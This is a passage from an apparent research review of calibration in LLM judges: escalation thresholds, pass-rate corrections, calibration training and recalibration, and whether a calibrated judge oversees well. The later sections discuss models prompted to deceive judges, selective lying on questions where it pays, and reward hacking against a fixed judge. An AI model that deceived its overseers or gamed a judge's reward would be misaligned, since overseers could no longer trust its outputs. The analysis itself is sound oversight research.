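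Li and colleagues got good results from tuning the confidence threshold alone. JEV judged 1,610 pairs of answers, and the 31% on which JEV's confidence fell below a previously chosen threshold went to GPT-6. The combined system was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new sets of tasks, where JEV was 14 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6, they used 100 labels from each set to choose a threshold. The system then sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and matched its accuracy, but saved only a quarter of the cost.

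With only about 100 labels, how the developer tunes the threshold matters a great deal. Choosing the threshold that looked best on those labels carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. The risk fell to about 5% when Li and colleagues instead required the lower confidence bound on accuracy to be high enough.

No escalation threshold can correct errors that the second judge also makes. On tasks with detailed scoring rubrics, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three inexpensive language models also made nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Escalating cases to them saved money but was barely more accurate than using the best single judge.

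### When the exact probability matters

A tuned threshold is right only while the relative harm of different errors stays the same. Suppose a developer treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, and tunes G's threshold to 0.5. If accepting a wrong answer later becomes nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, keeping that threshold gives an average loss of 1.00 per answer, compared with 0.40 at the correct threshold of 0.9. Because G is calibrated, the developer can calculate the new threshold without new labels, whereas an uncalibrated judge would have to be tuned again on labelled cases. Calibration matters most when the relative harm differs from case to case, as when one system checks both medical advice and film recommendations.

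Calibration also matters when a system combines probabilities from several judges, because one overconfident judge can outweigh the others. Suppose E gives an answer a 0.99 probability of being correct, a second, calibrated judge gives it 0.2, their errors are independent, and half of all answers are correct. Multiplying the odds gives 99 × 0.25 = 24.75, or a probability of 0.96, so the system accepts the answer at a threshold of 0.9. If recalibration lowers E's probability to 0.8, the odds are 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the probability is 0.5, so the system does not accept it.

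A training reward equal to the judge's probability depends on exact values too, even in GRPO, which standardises rewards within each group of answers. Suppose a judge gives three answers 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. After standardisation, the middle answer has an advantage of 0.49, so training makes answers like it more likely. Temperature scaling with T = 3.31 changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.66 and 0.8, which keeps the order the same but cuts the middle answer's advantage to 0.05, so training hardly reinforces it. Recalibrating E would have no such effect, because E gives only two values, and standardisation produces the same advantages as long as those values stay distinct and in the same order.

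### Trust or Escalate

A developer may want to limit the error rate rather than decide how bad each mistake is. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for this. A cheap judge compares two answers and gives its verdict if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge, and if the strongest judge isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict.

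The confidence measure simulates a group of human raters. The judge is prompted five times, each time with five examples of one person's past preferences, and its token probabilities for each answer are averaged. The higher average is the confidence. Compared with an ordinary token probability, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723 on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers. Most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating people, because examples with random preferences still gave an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705.

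The method sets each judge's threshold with about 500 cases that people have labelled:

1. Start with a very high threshold and count how often the judge's verdicts above it disagree with people.
2. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate, using the binomial distribution.
3. If the bound is within the allowed rate, lower the threshold and test again.
4. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

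Suppose the allowed disagreement is 10%, the confidence level is 90%, and 100 verdicts are above the threshold. The threshold passes with five disagreements, which give an upper bound of 9.1% on the disagreement rate, but fails with six, which give 10.3%. For a chain of judges, Jung and colleagues set each later threshold using only the cases that earlier judges did not decide, and divide the permitted 10% chance of failure equally among the judges.

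The guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability over the choice of labelled cases, the verdicts the system gives will agree with people at least as often as the target requires. The table shows how often three methods reached the target in 1,000 random splits of the data and, in brackets, the average share of cases each judged. The first two methods used GPT-4-turbo alone.

| Data | Target agreement | Threshold equal to the target | Lowest threshold that met the target on labelled cases | Trust or Escalate |
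|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 42.0% (89.6%) | 47.5% (57.7%) | 90.8% (55.7%) |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 0.1% (95.2%) | 54.4% (60.9%) | 91.0% (63.2%) |
| Auto-J | 80% | 2.4% (72.0%) | 56.5% (42.9%) | 90.2% (42.6%) |

Using the target as the threshold usually failed here, though it would work with a calibrated judge. Tuning the threshold to meet the target exactly on the labelled cases failed about half the time, because it left no margin for sampling error.

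Higher targets leave many cases without a verdict. On the summaries, *Trust or Escalate* judged 96.0% of cases with a target of 70%, but only 28.9% with a target of 95%. People also disagreed more on the Chatbot Arena cases it left out, where 81.5% of raters sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the cases it judged.

With five prompts, the method cost 2.8 times as much on Chatbot Arena as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With a single simulated rater, it cost 0.66 times as much and still judged 60.9% of cases, compared with 63.2% with five prompts. Neither cost includes paying people to judge the rest.

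This method needs confidence scores that rank cases usefully, but the scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities. The simulated raters help because they improve this ranking, which lets the system judge more cases at the same target.

The guarantee also requires the labelled cases to come from the same distribution as the new ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this requirement by setting thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to answers from another. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs.

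Results with other judges were worse. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* used a chain of open models ending in GPT-OSS-120B, with a target of 85%. The method reached the target in 90.8% of runs on AlpacaEval, but in only 73.6% on the summaries and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper attributes such failures to the assumption that agreement rises with confidence. Its own learned measure of confidence raised the HH-RLHF figure only to 51.6%.

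That explanation is incomplete. If agreement doesn't rise with confidence, the search may stop too early and leave more cases unjudged, but the guarantee should still hold because the thresholds are tested in a fixed order. Suppose 0.8 is the first threshold with too much true disagreement. A single judge can end up with a threshold of 0.8 or lower only if the test at 0.8 passes by mistake, which happens at most 10% of the time. Noise in the test sets could explain a small shortfall, but probably not one this large, so the cause is unclear.

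Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average of the accepted verdicts, so it can allow individual acceptances that aren't worth the risk. Suppose accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 4 and rejecting a right one has a loss of 1, which gives an acceptance threshold of 0.8. A rule that at least 80% of accepted answers must be correct would let G accept both its 0.95 group and its 0.7 group, because 40 of those 50 answers are correct. The average loss would then be 0.50 per answer, compared with 0.35 if G accepted only the 0.95 group.

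In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web and assesses the answer again, and the case goes to a person only if the judge is still uncertain. Unlike recalibration, the search can give the judge new information and so improve its resolution.

### Decisions about averages

Some decisions, such as whether to release a model, depend on its overall success rate. A judge can estimate this rate correctly even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. In the example, E's probabilities average 0.5, which is the true share of correct answers.

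When the judge gives only verdicts, a developer can correct the pass rate using two figures measured on labelled cases: sensitivity (the share of right answers the judge passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails). If the true success rate is θ, the expected pass rate is

pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

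θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and passes 60% of a model's answers. The corrected success rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Of 100 answers, the judge passes 45 of the 50 right ones and 15 of the 50 wrong ones. A developer who requires a success rate of 55% would release the model based on the raw rate of 60%, but not based on the corrected rate of 50%.

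This judge's raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. It also understates differences between models, since a true improvement of ten points raises the pass rate by only six. But if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two models, the correction can't change which one ranks higher. The correction also can't identify the 15 wrong answers that passed.

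The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge assesses 1,000 answers, and people label 200 others to measure its errors. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's pass rate and subtracts its average error on the labelled answers. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. Their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues give these standard errors for the example:

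| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | 0.035 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 0.052 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.034 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.029 |

The developer would get a more precise answer from the human labels alone than from correcting the judge's verdicts for its sensitivity and specificity. Even with unlimited verdicts, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition for this improvement, though GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier AlpacaEval.

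Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples, but they assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the same population as the new ones. Suppose instead that 75% of the labelled answers are correct, but only 50% of the new ones are. The judge's average error on the labelled answers is then zero, so prediction-powered inference leaves the pass rate for the new answers at 60%. The sensitivity and specificity correction still gives 50%.

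That advantage disappears if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot. If the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5 without the developer knowing, the judge passes 70% of the answers from a model that is right half the time, and the corrected estimate of its success rate is 67%.

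## Does training or adjusting a judge for calibration improve its decisions in practice?

Several experiments have made judges or other models better calibrated, but few have tested whether this led to better decisions. In those few, most of the improvement in decisions seems to have come from better ranking or added information, and one common adjustment made decisions worse.

### A judge fine-tuned on human judgments

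In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) needed a calibrated judge so they could use its confidence as a reward for training debaters. The debaters were versions of Llama-3-8B that argued about short stories the judge could not read. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge and was asked for a probability, it was overconfident. It also agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they argued for the right answer only half the time, so it must have agreed with at least 44% of those who were wrong.

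Arnesen et al. fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from experiments by Michael et al. and Khan et al. They trained it to predict the human judges' verdicts and confidence rather than the official answers. Roughly 10% of these verdicts may have been wrong. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts of both kinds. Its best-calibrated output was the token probabilities for the two debaters' names, rather than its stated confidence. These probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 before fine-tuning but not after.

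The training method may explain this. Fine-tuning usually minimises log loss on each token, which moves the probability the judge gives a debater's name towards the share of human judges who chose that debater in similar cases. This also copies people's mistakes. Suppose debater A is right in 98% of a group of transcripts, and human judges err at random 10% of the time. They would then choose A in 88% of the transcripts, so a judge that learned to match them would be underconfident by ten points.

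To train the debaters, Arnesen and colleagues had each one write two alternative speeches for the same side and measured the judge's confidence in that side at the end of the debate. If the two speeches led to confidences C₁ and C₂, the target probability that the first speech was better was

1 / (1 + e^(−7(C₁ − C₂))).

For confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, this gives 0.80. The standard version of the training method uses only which confidence is higher, so it would treat the first speech as certainly better.

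They also tried the logarithm of the confidence and its log-odds as rewards. Log-odds give much more weight to changes near 0 and 1. For example, raising the judge's confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 2.20. Debaters trained on log-odds won 71% of their debates against debaters trained on the order alone, and those trained on the logarithm won 67%. Against debaters trained on the raw confidence, they won 42% and 41% respectively. The size of the judge's confidence was therefore useful for training debaters to win. But winning means persuading the judge, and a poorly calibrated judge's confidence might have been just as useful for that.

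The judge was four percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the same debaters before this stage of training. The judge did not change between the two measurements, so the gain came from the debaters, who quoted almost twice as much of the story after training. Training consultants in the same way had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy.

This design can't show whether calibration contributed to the four points, because fine-tuning improved the judge's accuracy and calibration together. Arnesen and colleagues did not train debaters against the original GPT-4-Turbo, or against a judge that was equally accurate but worse calibrated. The choice of judge may have made little difference in debate, since debaters' win rates under an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the fine-tuned judge. For consultants, the correlation was only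 0.51. However, GPT-4o judged debaters that had already trained against the fine-tuned judge, so it is unclear how debaters trained against GPT-4o would have performed.

The fine-tuned judge's calibration may not have carried over to the new consultants. The consultants argued for the right answer half the time throughout, but the judge sided with them only 36% of the time at first and 50% after they had trained to persuade it. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the judge was sceptical at first because its training data came from people and GPT-4 models, whose arguments were different or better.

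They also tested an adjustment that needs no labels. They ran two separate consultancies on each question, one for each answer, and combined the judge's confidence from both. This raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. If a judge gives 0.9 to a consultant who is right and 0.6 to one who is wrong, it believes both when it hears them separately, but comparing the two numbers leads to the right answer. The comparison cancels a general tendency to believe consultants. However, the second consultant also supplies new evidence, which may account for some of the four-point gain.

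### Rewarding calibration with a proper score

Calibration training can also use the correct answers directly. As described earlier, Damani and colleagues gave a model one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence. Other proper scores also work if their penalties are bounded and the reward for a correct answer is large enough. For example, if confidence is limited to between 0.01 and 0.99, log loss works when a correct answer earns more than ln 99, or about 4.6 points. With a smaller reward, a model whose best answer is very unlikely to be right could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. A judge that reports the probability that someone else's answer is correct can't choose an easier answer to assess, so any strictly proper score works without the added reward.

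Wang and colleagues, whose September 2026 work on confidence habits was cited earlier, measured this reward's effects on accuracy and calibration separately. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of general reasoning problems. In some versions, they first fine-tuned the model on examples that covered the whole confidence scale.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | General accuracy | General AUROC | General ECE |
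|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for correct answers | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| Correct answers and Brier score | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Examples only | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Examples, then correct answers and Brier score | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

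Adding the Brier score to the reward more than halved ECE on maths and changed accuracy by about a point. It also raised AUROC, which a strictly increasing recalibration map can't do, so the training seems to have improved more than reliability. AUROC did not rise during the training run that Wang and colleagues plotted, however, which is a little puzzling. The improvement was smaller on general reasoning, where the model's Brier score after training with the Brier reward was 0.311, still worse than the 0.25 it would have had by always stating 50%. With the examples first, the score was 0.232.

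To make the examples, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 attempts at each question. The target confidence for each attempt was the average of two numbers: the share of all attempts at that question that were correct, and a 1 if this attempt was correct or a 0 if it was wrong. If 40% of the attempts were correct, the target was 0.7 for a correct attempt and 0.2 for a wrong one. The average target is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, which matches the share correct, but the model still learns to give its wrong attempts less confidence. Because 61% of the targets were 0 or 1, the researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learned confidence from all the attempts but reasoning only from the correct ones.

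Calibration and ranking need separate measures because one can improve while the other gets worse. On general reasoning, the examples alone cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model's average confidence moved closer to its accuracy, but its confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested two kinds of decision. In the first, the model answered only when its confidence was above a threshold, which they set using labelled questions to keep the error rate within a limit.

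| Questions and error limit | Share answered, Brier reward | Share answered, examples first | Share answered with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 10% | 31.4% | 62.6% | 82.0% |
| Maths, 20% | 86.4% | 88.6% | 92.3% |
| General reasoning, 20% | 0% | 20.3% | 54.5% |

These gains are large at the stricter limits, but better reliability can't explain them. The threshold came from labelled questions, so a strictly increasing recalibration map would not have changed which questions were answered. The gains must come mainly from better ranking, and partly from slightly higher accuracy.

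In the second test, the model passed maths questions to a stronger model when its confidence was low. When the allowed loss of accuracy was two percentage points, the examples reduced the share passed on from 45.9% to 39.2%. But the combined system's accuracy also fell, from 83.3% to 82.5%, so part of the reduction came from using more of the allowed loss. Neither test included the model trained only for correct answers, so the tests don't show how much the Brier reward itself improved decisions.

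In all these experiments, the models rated their own answers rather than another system's. A model that has just solved a problem may have information about its uncertainty that a judge reading the solution lacks. The results are a reason to try this training on judges, but they aren't evidence that it would work equally well for them.

### Moving a recalibration map to a new task

Recalibration takes much less computation than training, but a recalibration map fitted on one task may not suit another. Afrin and Shihab tested this in their September 2026 audit of 13 judges on eight tasks: maths, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes-or-no questions, summarisation, coding, and questions about common misconceptions. For each judge, they fitted a map on each task and applied it to the other seven, giving 56 transfers.

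Of the 1,176 transfers, 448 produced the main results, using eight judges of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Another 224 used four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 56 used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the final 448 repeated the main test with answers from a different model. Each task had 40 answers. When a task was the new one, 16 were available as labelled examples and the other 24 formed the test set.

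| Recalibration method | Labels used for fitting | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | One old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One old task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | Seven old tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

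Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task did best on both measures. It also did best with answers from the second model, where it made only 5% of transfers worse. Platt scaling fitted on an old task made a third of transfers worse in the main test, probably because it includes a shift that adapts to the old task's share of correct answers. If 90% of answers were correct in the old task and 30% are correct in the new one, the shift is still fitted to 90%. Temperature scaling has no shift, so it avoids this error.

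Much of this improvement may have come simply from pulling badly overconfident probabilities towards 0.5. Replacing every probability with 0.5 would have lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.25. That reduction of 0.164 is larger than the one from temperature scaling fitted on one old task, and almost the same as the one from fitting it on seven. The best method reached 0.243, which is only slightly lower. The judges' original probabilities also contained little useful information to preserve, since their average AUROC was only 0.611.

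Temperature scaling also had no effect on decisions in the audit's own test, where the system accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, with a penalty of 0.5. Temperature scaling never moves a probability across 0.5, so it could lower the Brier score by 0.147 without changing any decisions. It might have helped at a threshold of 0.9, but Afrin and Shihab didn't test one.

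Platt scaling did change decisions. Fitting it on the seven other tasks together cut the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and caused the rise in decision cost mentioned earlier, from 0.507 to 0.728. But if accepting a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.5, accepting 37% of answers and abstaining on the rest can cost at most 0.685 per answer, which is less than the reported 0.728. The reported figures would make sense if they added the error rate among accepted answers to the average cost of abstaining across all answers. In that case, Platt scaling still made decisions worse, but the cost per answer rose only from about 0.41 to 0.47.

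Platt scaling fitted on labels from an old task made Brier scores worse on average, especially for the strongest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters started with an average Brier score of 0.299, where lower is better. Old labels raised it by 0.018 on average and made 55% of transfers worse, while 16 labels from the new task lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Old labels raised its score by 0.052, and new labels lowered it by 0.052 without making any transfer worse. Some of the benefit of new labels probably comes from learning the share of correct answers in the new task, which doesn't help the judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

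### Can a developer do without new labels?

Afrin and Shihab show with a simple example that comparing the share of correct answers on two tasks can completely fail to reveal whether a calibration map from the old task will work on the new one. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and both probabilities are right on the old task. They are still right on one new task, but on another, 75% of the answers rated 0.25 are correct and 25% of those rated 0.75 are. Half the answers are correct on each of the three tasks, but the calibration error is 0 on the first new task and 0.5 on the second.

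A large gap can prove that a map has failed if the judge's average probability hasn't moved to match it. But Afrin and Shihab's test for this needs many labels. With 1,024 labelled answers per task, it detected only 13% of the maps whose calibration error was above 0.10, and with 16 it detected none. Measuring the judge's Brier score on the 16 new labels predicted a map's performance better, and using those labels to fit a new map was better still.

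No method can guarantee calibration without labels from the new task. To prove this, Afrin and Shihab imagine a task in which every answer looks the same and gets the same score from the judge. In one version, 25% of the answers are correct, and in another, 75% are. Without labels, a method gets identical data in both versions, so it has to give the same probability. The safest choice is 0.5, which is off by 0.25 in either version.

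Methods that use unlabelled data therefore rely on assumptions about what has changed. Importance weighting assumes that a given input is equally likely to be correct on both tasks, and gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. In a simulation built to satisfy this assumption, it improved the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. On the real tasks it made no difference, because no old cases were similar enough to the new ones. A simple classifier could nearly always tell which task a question came from. A second method assumes that only the share of correct answers has changed. It worsened the Brier score by 0.023 on average and made 49% of transfers worse.

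The audit has several limits as evidence about oversight:

- As noted earlier, individual results are noisy, and the main transfers reuse the same eight judges and tasks.
- Most of the judges were small, and all the answers came from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The only frontier judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is no longer close to the frontier.
- The judges saw a reference answer, which an overseer of a stronger model would not have.
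- The prompt kept only the first 300 characters of each answer and 200 of each reference, so the end of a longer solution or program was missing. This may be one reason why even Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored poorly.
- The labels for summaries and misconceptions came from rough measures of word overlap, with a small model deciding the borderline cases.

### Calibration within subgroups

A single recalibration map gives the same new probability to all answers that had the same original one, so it can't correct errors that differ between groups. In an earlier example, judge C gave 0.5 to 50 long answers, of which 35 were correct, and to 50 short ones, of which 15 were correct. A map that also uses length would change these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. If only the long answers were then accepted, 70% of accepted answers would be correct, compared with 50% if all were accepted. Multicalibration extends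 this idea by requiring a judge to be approximately calibrated within many groups at once.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, published in October 2026, tests multicalibration on judges that predict which of two answers people prefer. It checks for biases in the groups described earlier, which are based on answer order, length and model family. The method converts each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding and subtracts one from the other. It then uses a compressed version of the difference and the judge's stated confidence to find groups of cases where that confidence is too high or too low, and corrects the confidence in those groups. Developers don't have to specify the groups, but doing so usually helps.

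The worst calibration error among groups defined by length fell from 22.5% to 5.6% on PKU, a set of safety-related comparisons labelled by which answer is more helpful. It fell to 2.8% when the method was given the groups. On MT-Bench, which has only 709 comparisons, the error fell from 16.2% to 13.5% without the groups and to 12.3% with them. Finding and correcting errors in many groups takes far more labels than fitting a single temperature.

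The study also proves a link between calibration and decisions. Suppose a corrected judge changes 10% of its verdicts and has an average confidence of 65% in the new ones. If that confidence is calibrated within the groups defined by the original verdicts, 65% of the changes are right and 35% are wrong, so overall accuracy rises by 0.10 × (0.65 − 0.35), or three percentage points. If the judge is only approximately multicalibrated, accuracy is guaranteed to rise only when the gain calculated this way is larger than the loss that the remaining calibration error could cause.

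The judge in the main experiments was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. Temperature and Platt scaling gave the same results to two decimal places, so they share a column here:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Accuracy: original, scaled, multicalibrated | Log loss: original, scaled, multicalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 63%, 64%, 69% | 0.73, 0.63, 0.57 |
| Arena (user votes) | 53,800 | 63%, 65%, 68% | 0.76, 0.64, 0.60 |
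| PPE (user votes) | 10,200 | 64%, 65%, 67% | 0.74, 0.63, 0.61 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 86%, 88%, 93% | 0.36, 0.30, 0.21 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 79%, 80%, 81% | 0.49, 0.43, 0.41 |

Ordinary scaling provided more than half of the reduction in log loss on four of the five datasets, but accuracy rose by only one or two points. Even that small rise is odd for temperature scaling, which can't change a verdict, and it might reflect how the study handled probabilities of exactly 0.5. Multicalibration raised accuracy by two to seven points over the original judge.

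Calibration alone probably didn't cause those gains. The embeddings contain information about the answers that the judge's confidence does not, and on PKU the method learned from about 59,000 labelled comparisons, enough to train a useful preference model from scratch. Two other multicalibration methods, which used broader groups of similar comparisons, barely improved accuracy over ordinary scaling. The study doesn't compare its method with an ordinary classifier trained on the same embeddings, confidence and labels, which would show how much the calibration requirement itself adds.

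Most of the labels are also preferences. If people prefer longer answers regardless of quality, a judge calibrated to their choices within each length group will learn to prefer longer answers too.

### A comparison that would isolate calibration

To find out whether calibration improves decisions, an experiment has to change the judge's calibration while keeping its other information the same. One design would compare five versions of the same judge on a task where the judge sees no reference answer:

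| Version | Training | Probabilities | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Unadjusted | Calculated from costs |
| Recalibrated | None | Strictly increasing map | Calculated from costs |
| Tuned | None | Unadjusted | Chosen on labelled cases |
| Verdict-trained | Reward for correct verdicts | Strictly increasing map | Calculated from costs |
| Score-trained | Reward based on the Brier score | Strictly increasing map | Calculated from costs |

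The original and recalibrated versions rank all cases identically and have the same resolution, so any difference in the loss from their decisions comes from reliability. Comparing the recalibrated version with the tuned one tests whether calibrated probabilities lead to better decisions than a good cut-off. For that test, the loss from a wrong acceptance should vary from case to case, since with fixed losses the two versions should perform about equally well.

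The verdict-trained and score-trained versions should start from the same model and use the same labelled cases and amount of training. Because both are recalibrated afterwards, a difference between them would mostly reflect what the Brier reward adds to accuracy and resolution. The researchers should fit all the recalibration maps and tune all the thresholds on the same labelled cases from the new task, then test on different cases. They should set the costs before seeing any results, and include some that put the threshold well above 0.5.

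Such a test needs many more cases than the audit had. Suppose recalibration changes 10% of decisions, 60% of those changes are improvements, and all mistakes are equally serious. Recalibration then produces a net gain of two correct decisions per 100 cases. Detecting that gain with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2,000 independent cases.

A similar experiment could test the effect of calibration in training rewards. Researchers could start with a calibrated judge, like the one Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned, and make an overconfident copy by multiplying its log-odds by three, which changes a probability of 0.8 to 0.98. The copy would give the same verdicts and rank speeches in the same order. They would then train one set of debaters against each judge, adjusting the formula for speech preferences so that the preferences are equally strong on average for both.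 If, over several training runs, the judge found the right answer more often with one set of debaters than with the other, the difference would come from calibration.

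## Can a well-calibrated judge still be a poor overseer?

A judge can be accurate and calibrated without giving the model it oversees any reason to be honest. Calibration describes the judge's probabilities for the answers the model actually gave, but oversight also depends on how the judge would have responded if the model had argued for a different answer. For this reason, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues against ranking oversight protocols by the judge's accuracy or log loss.

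### A judge that always trusts the model

Their main example is a protocol called OpenTrust. The model chooses which of two answers to defend, and the judge always gives that answer a probability of 1. In their test on school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. A judge that always accepted Claude's answer would therefore have beaten most weak judges that tried to check its work, even though OpenTrust provides no oversight.

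A probability of 1 leads to an infinite log loss at the first mistake, but a slightly less trusting judge avoids this. Suppose the judge always gives the model's answer a probability of 0.9:

| Model gives the right answer | Judge's accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.204 |

The judge in the first row looks excellent, but if its probability is the model's training reward, the model receives 0.9 whether its answer is right or wrong, so it has no incentive to be honest. If the honesty rate then falls to 50% for some other reason, the judge's scores get much worse. Recalibrating the judge to output 0.5 would bring ECE back to zero, but the model would still have no incentive to be honest.

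Whether resolution shows this judge's weakness depends on which probability the study scores. If it scores the probability that the model's answer is correct, the judge always gives 0.9 and has a resolution of zero. But if it scores the probability that answer A is correct, and A is correct half the time, the judge gives 0.9 when the model defends A and 0.1 when the model defends B. The judge's resolution is then 0.16 out of a possible 0.25, although all the information came from the model.

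### Agent score difference

Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much better the model does by arguing for the truth. The researcher runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the model defending the true answer and once with it defending a false one. The agent score difference is

ln p_true − ln p_false,

where p_true is the judge's probability for the true answer after the model has defended it, and p_false is its probability for the false answer after the model has defended that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the always-trusting judge, both are 0.9 and the difference is zero.

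The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. They do add up to 1 in a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, because the judge reads the same exchange whichever side we call "the model". The agent score difference then equals the judge's log-odds for the true answer, so it measures the same thing as the judge's own score. The two measures differ in consultancy, so Sudhir and colleagues object to the usual comparison of judge accuracy in debate and consultancy. That comparison mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

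They tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

| Protocol | Agent score difference (Brier version) |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

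These figures use a version based on the Brier score, which avoids infinite values. Its stated formula simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false), so it runs from −2 to 2. By that formula, the judge gave the true answer an average probability of about 0.81 alone and 0.84 to 0.86 after a debate. The improvement is small for an experiment with 100 questions and one judge.

The gap between consultancy and the other protocols is much larger. Sudhir and colleagues attribute it to the judge's conversation with the consultant, which they think makes the judge easier to manipulate. The prompts may also have contributed. Consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct and that their only goal was to convince the judge. Models that gave a single argument were instead asked for a plausible interpretation of the question that would make their answer right.

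The measure relies on models prompted to lie, but a model that learned during training to deceive might do so differently and more effectively. Like every calibration measure, it also needs questions with known answers, and Sudhir and colleagues warn that a protocol may do well only on such questions.

Lying can also benefit a model on some questions even when honesty does better on average. Suppose lying lowers the judge's probability by 0.7 on 90 questions and raises it by 0.5 on the other ten. Lying still lowers it by 0.58 on average, but a model that learns to recognise those ten questions will do better by lying on them. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

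A high agent score difference also doesn't make a judge useful for decisions. A judge that gives 0.02 to a defended truth and 0.01 to a defended lie would reject nearly everything, yet its difference is 0.69, more than twice that of the judge that gives 0.8 and 0.6.

### Training against a fixed judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested what happens when a model has many chances to find a judge's weaknesses. It used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model's verdicts supply the reward, to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the test problems itself and did not change during training.

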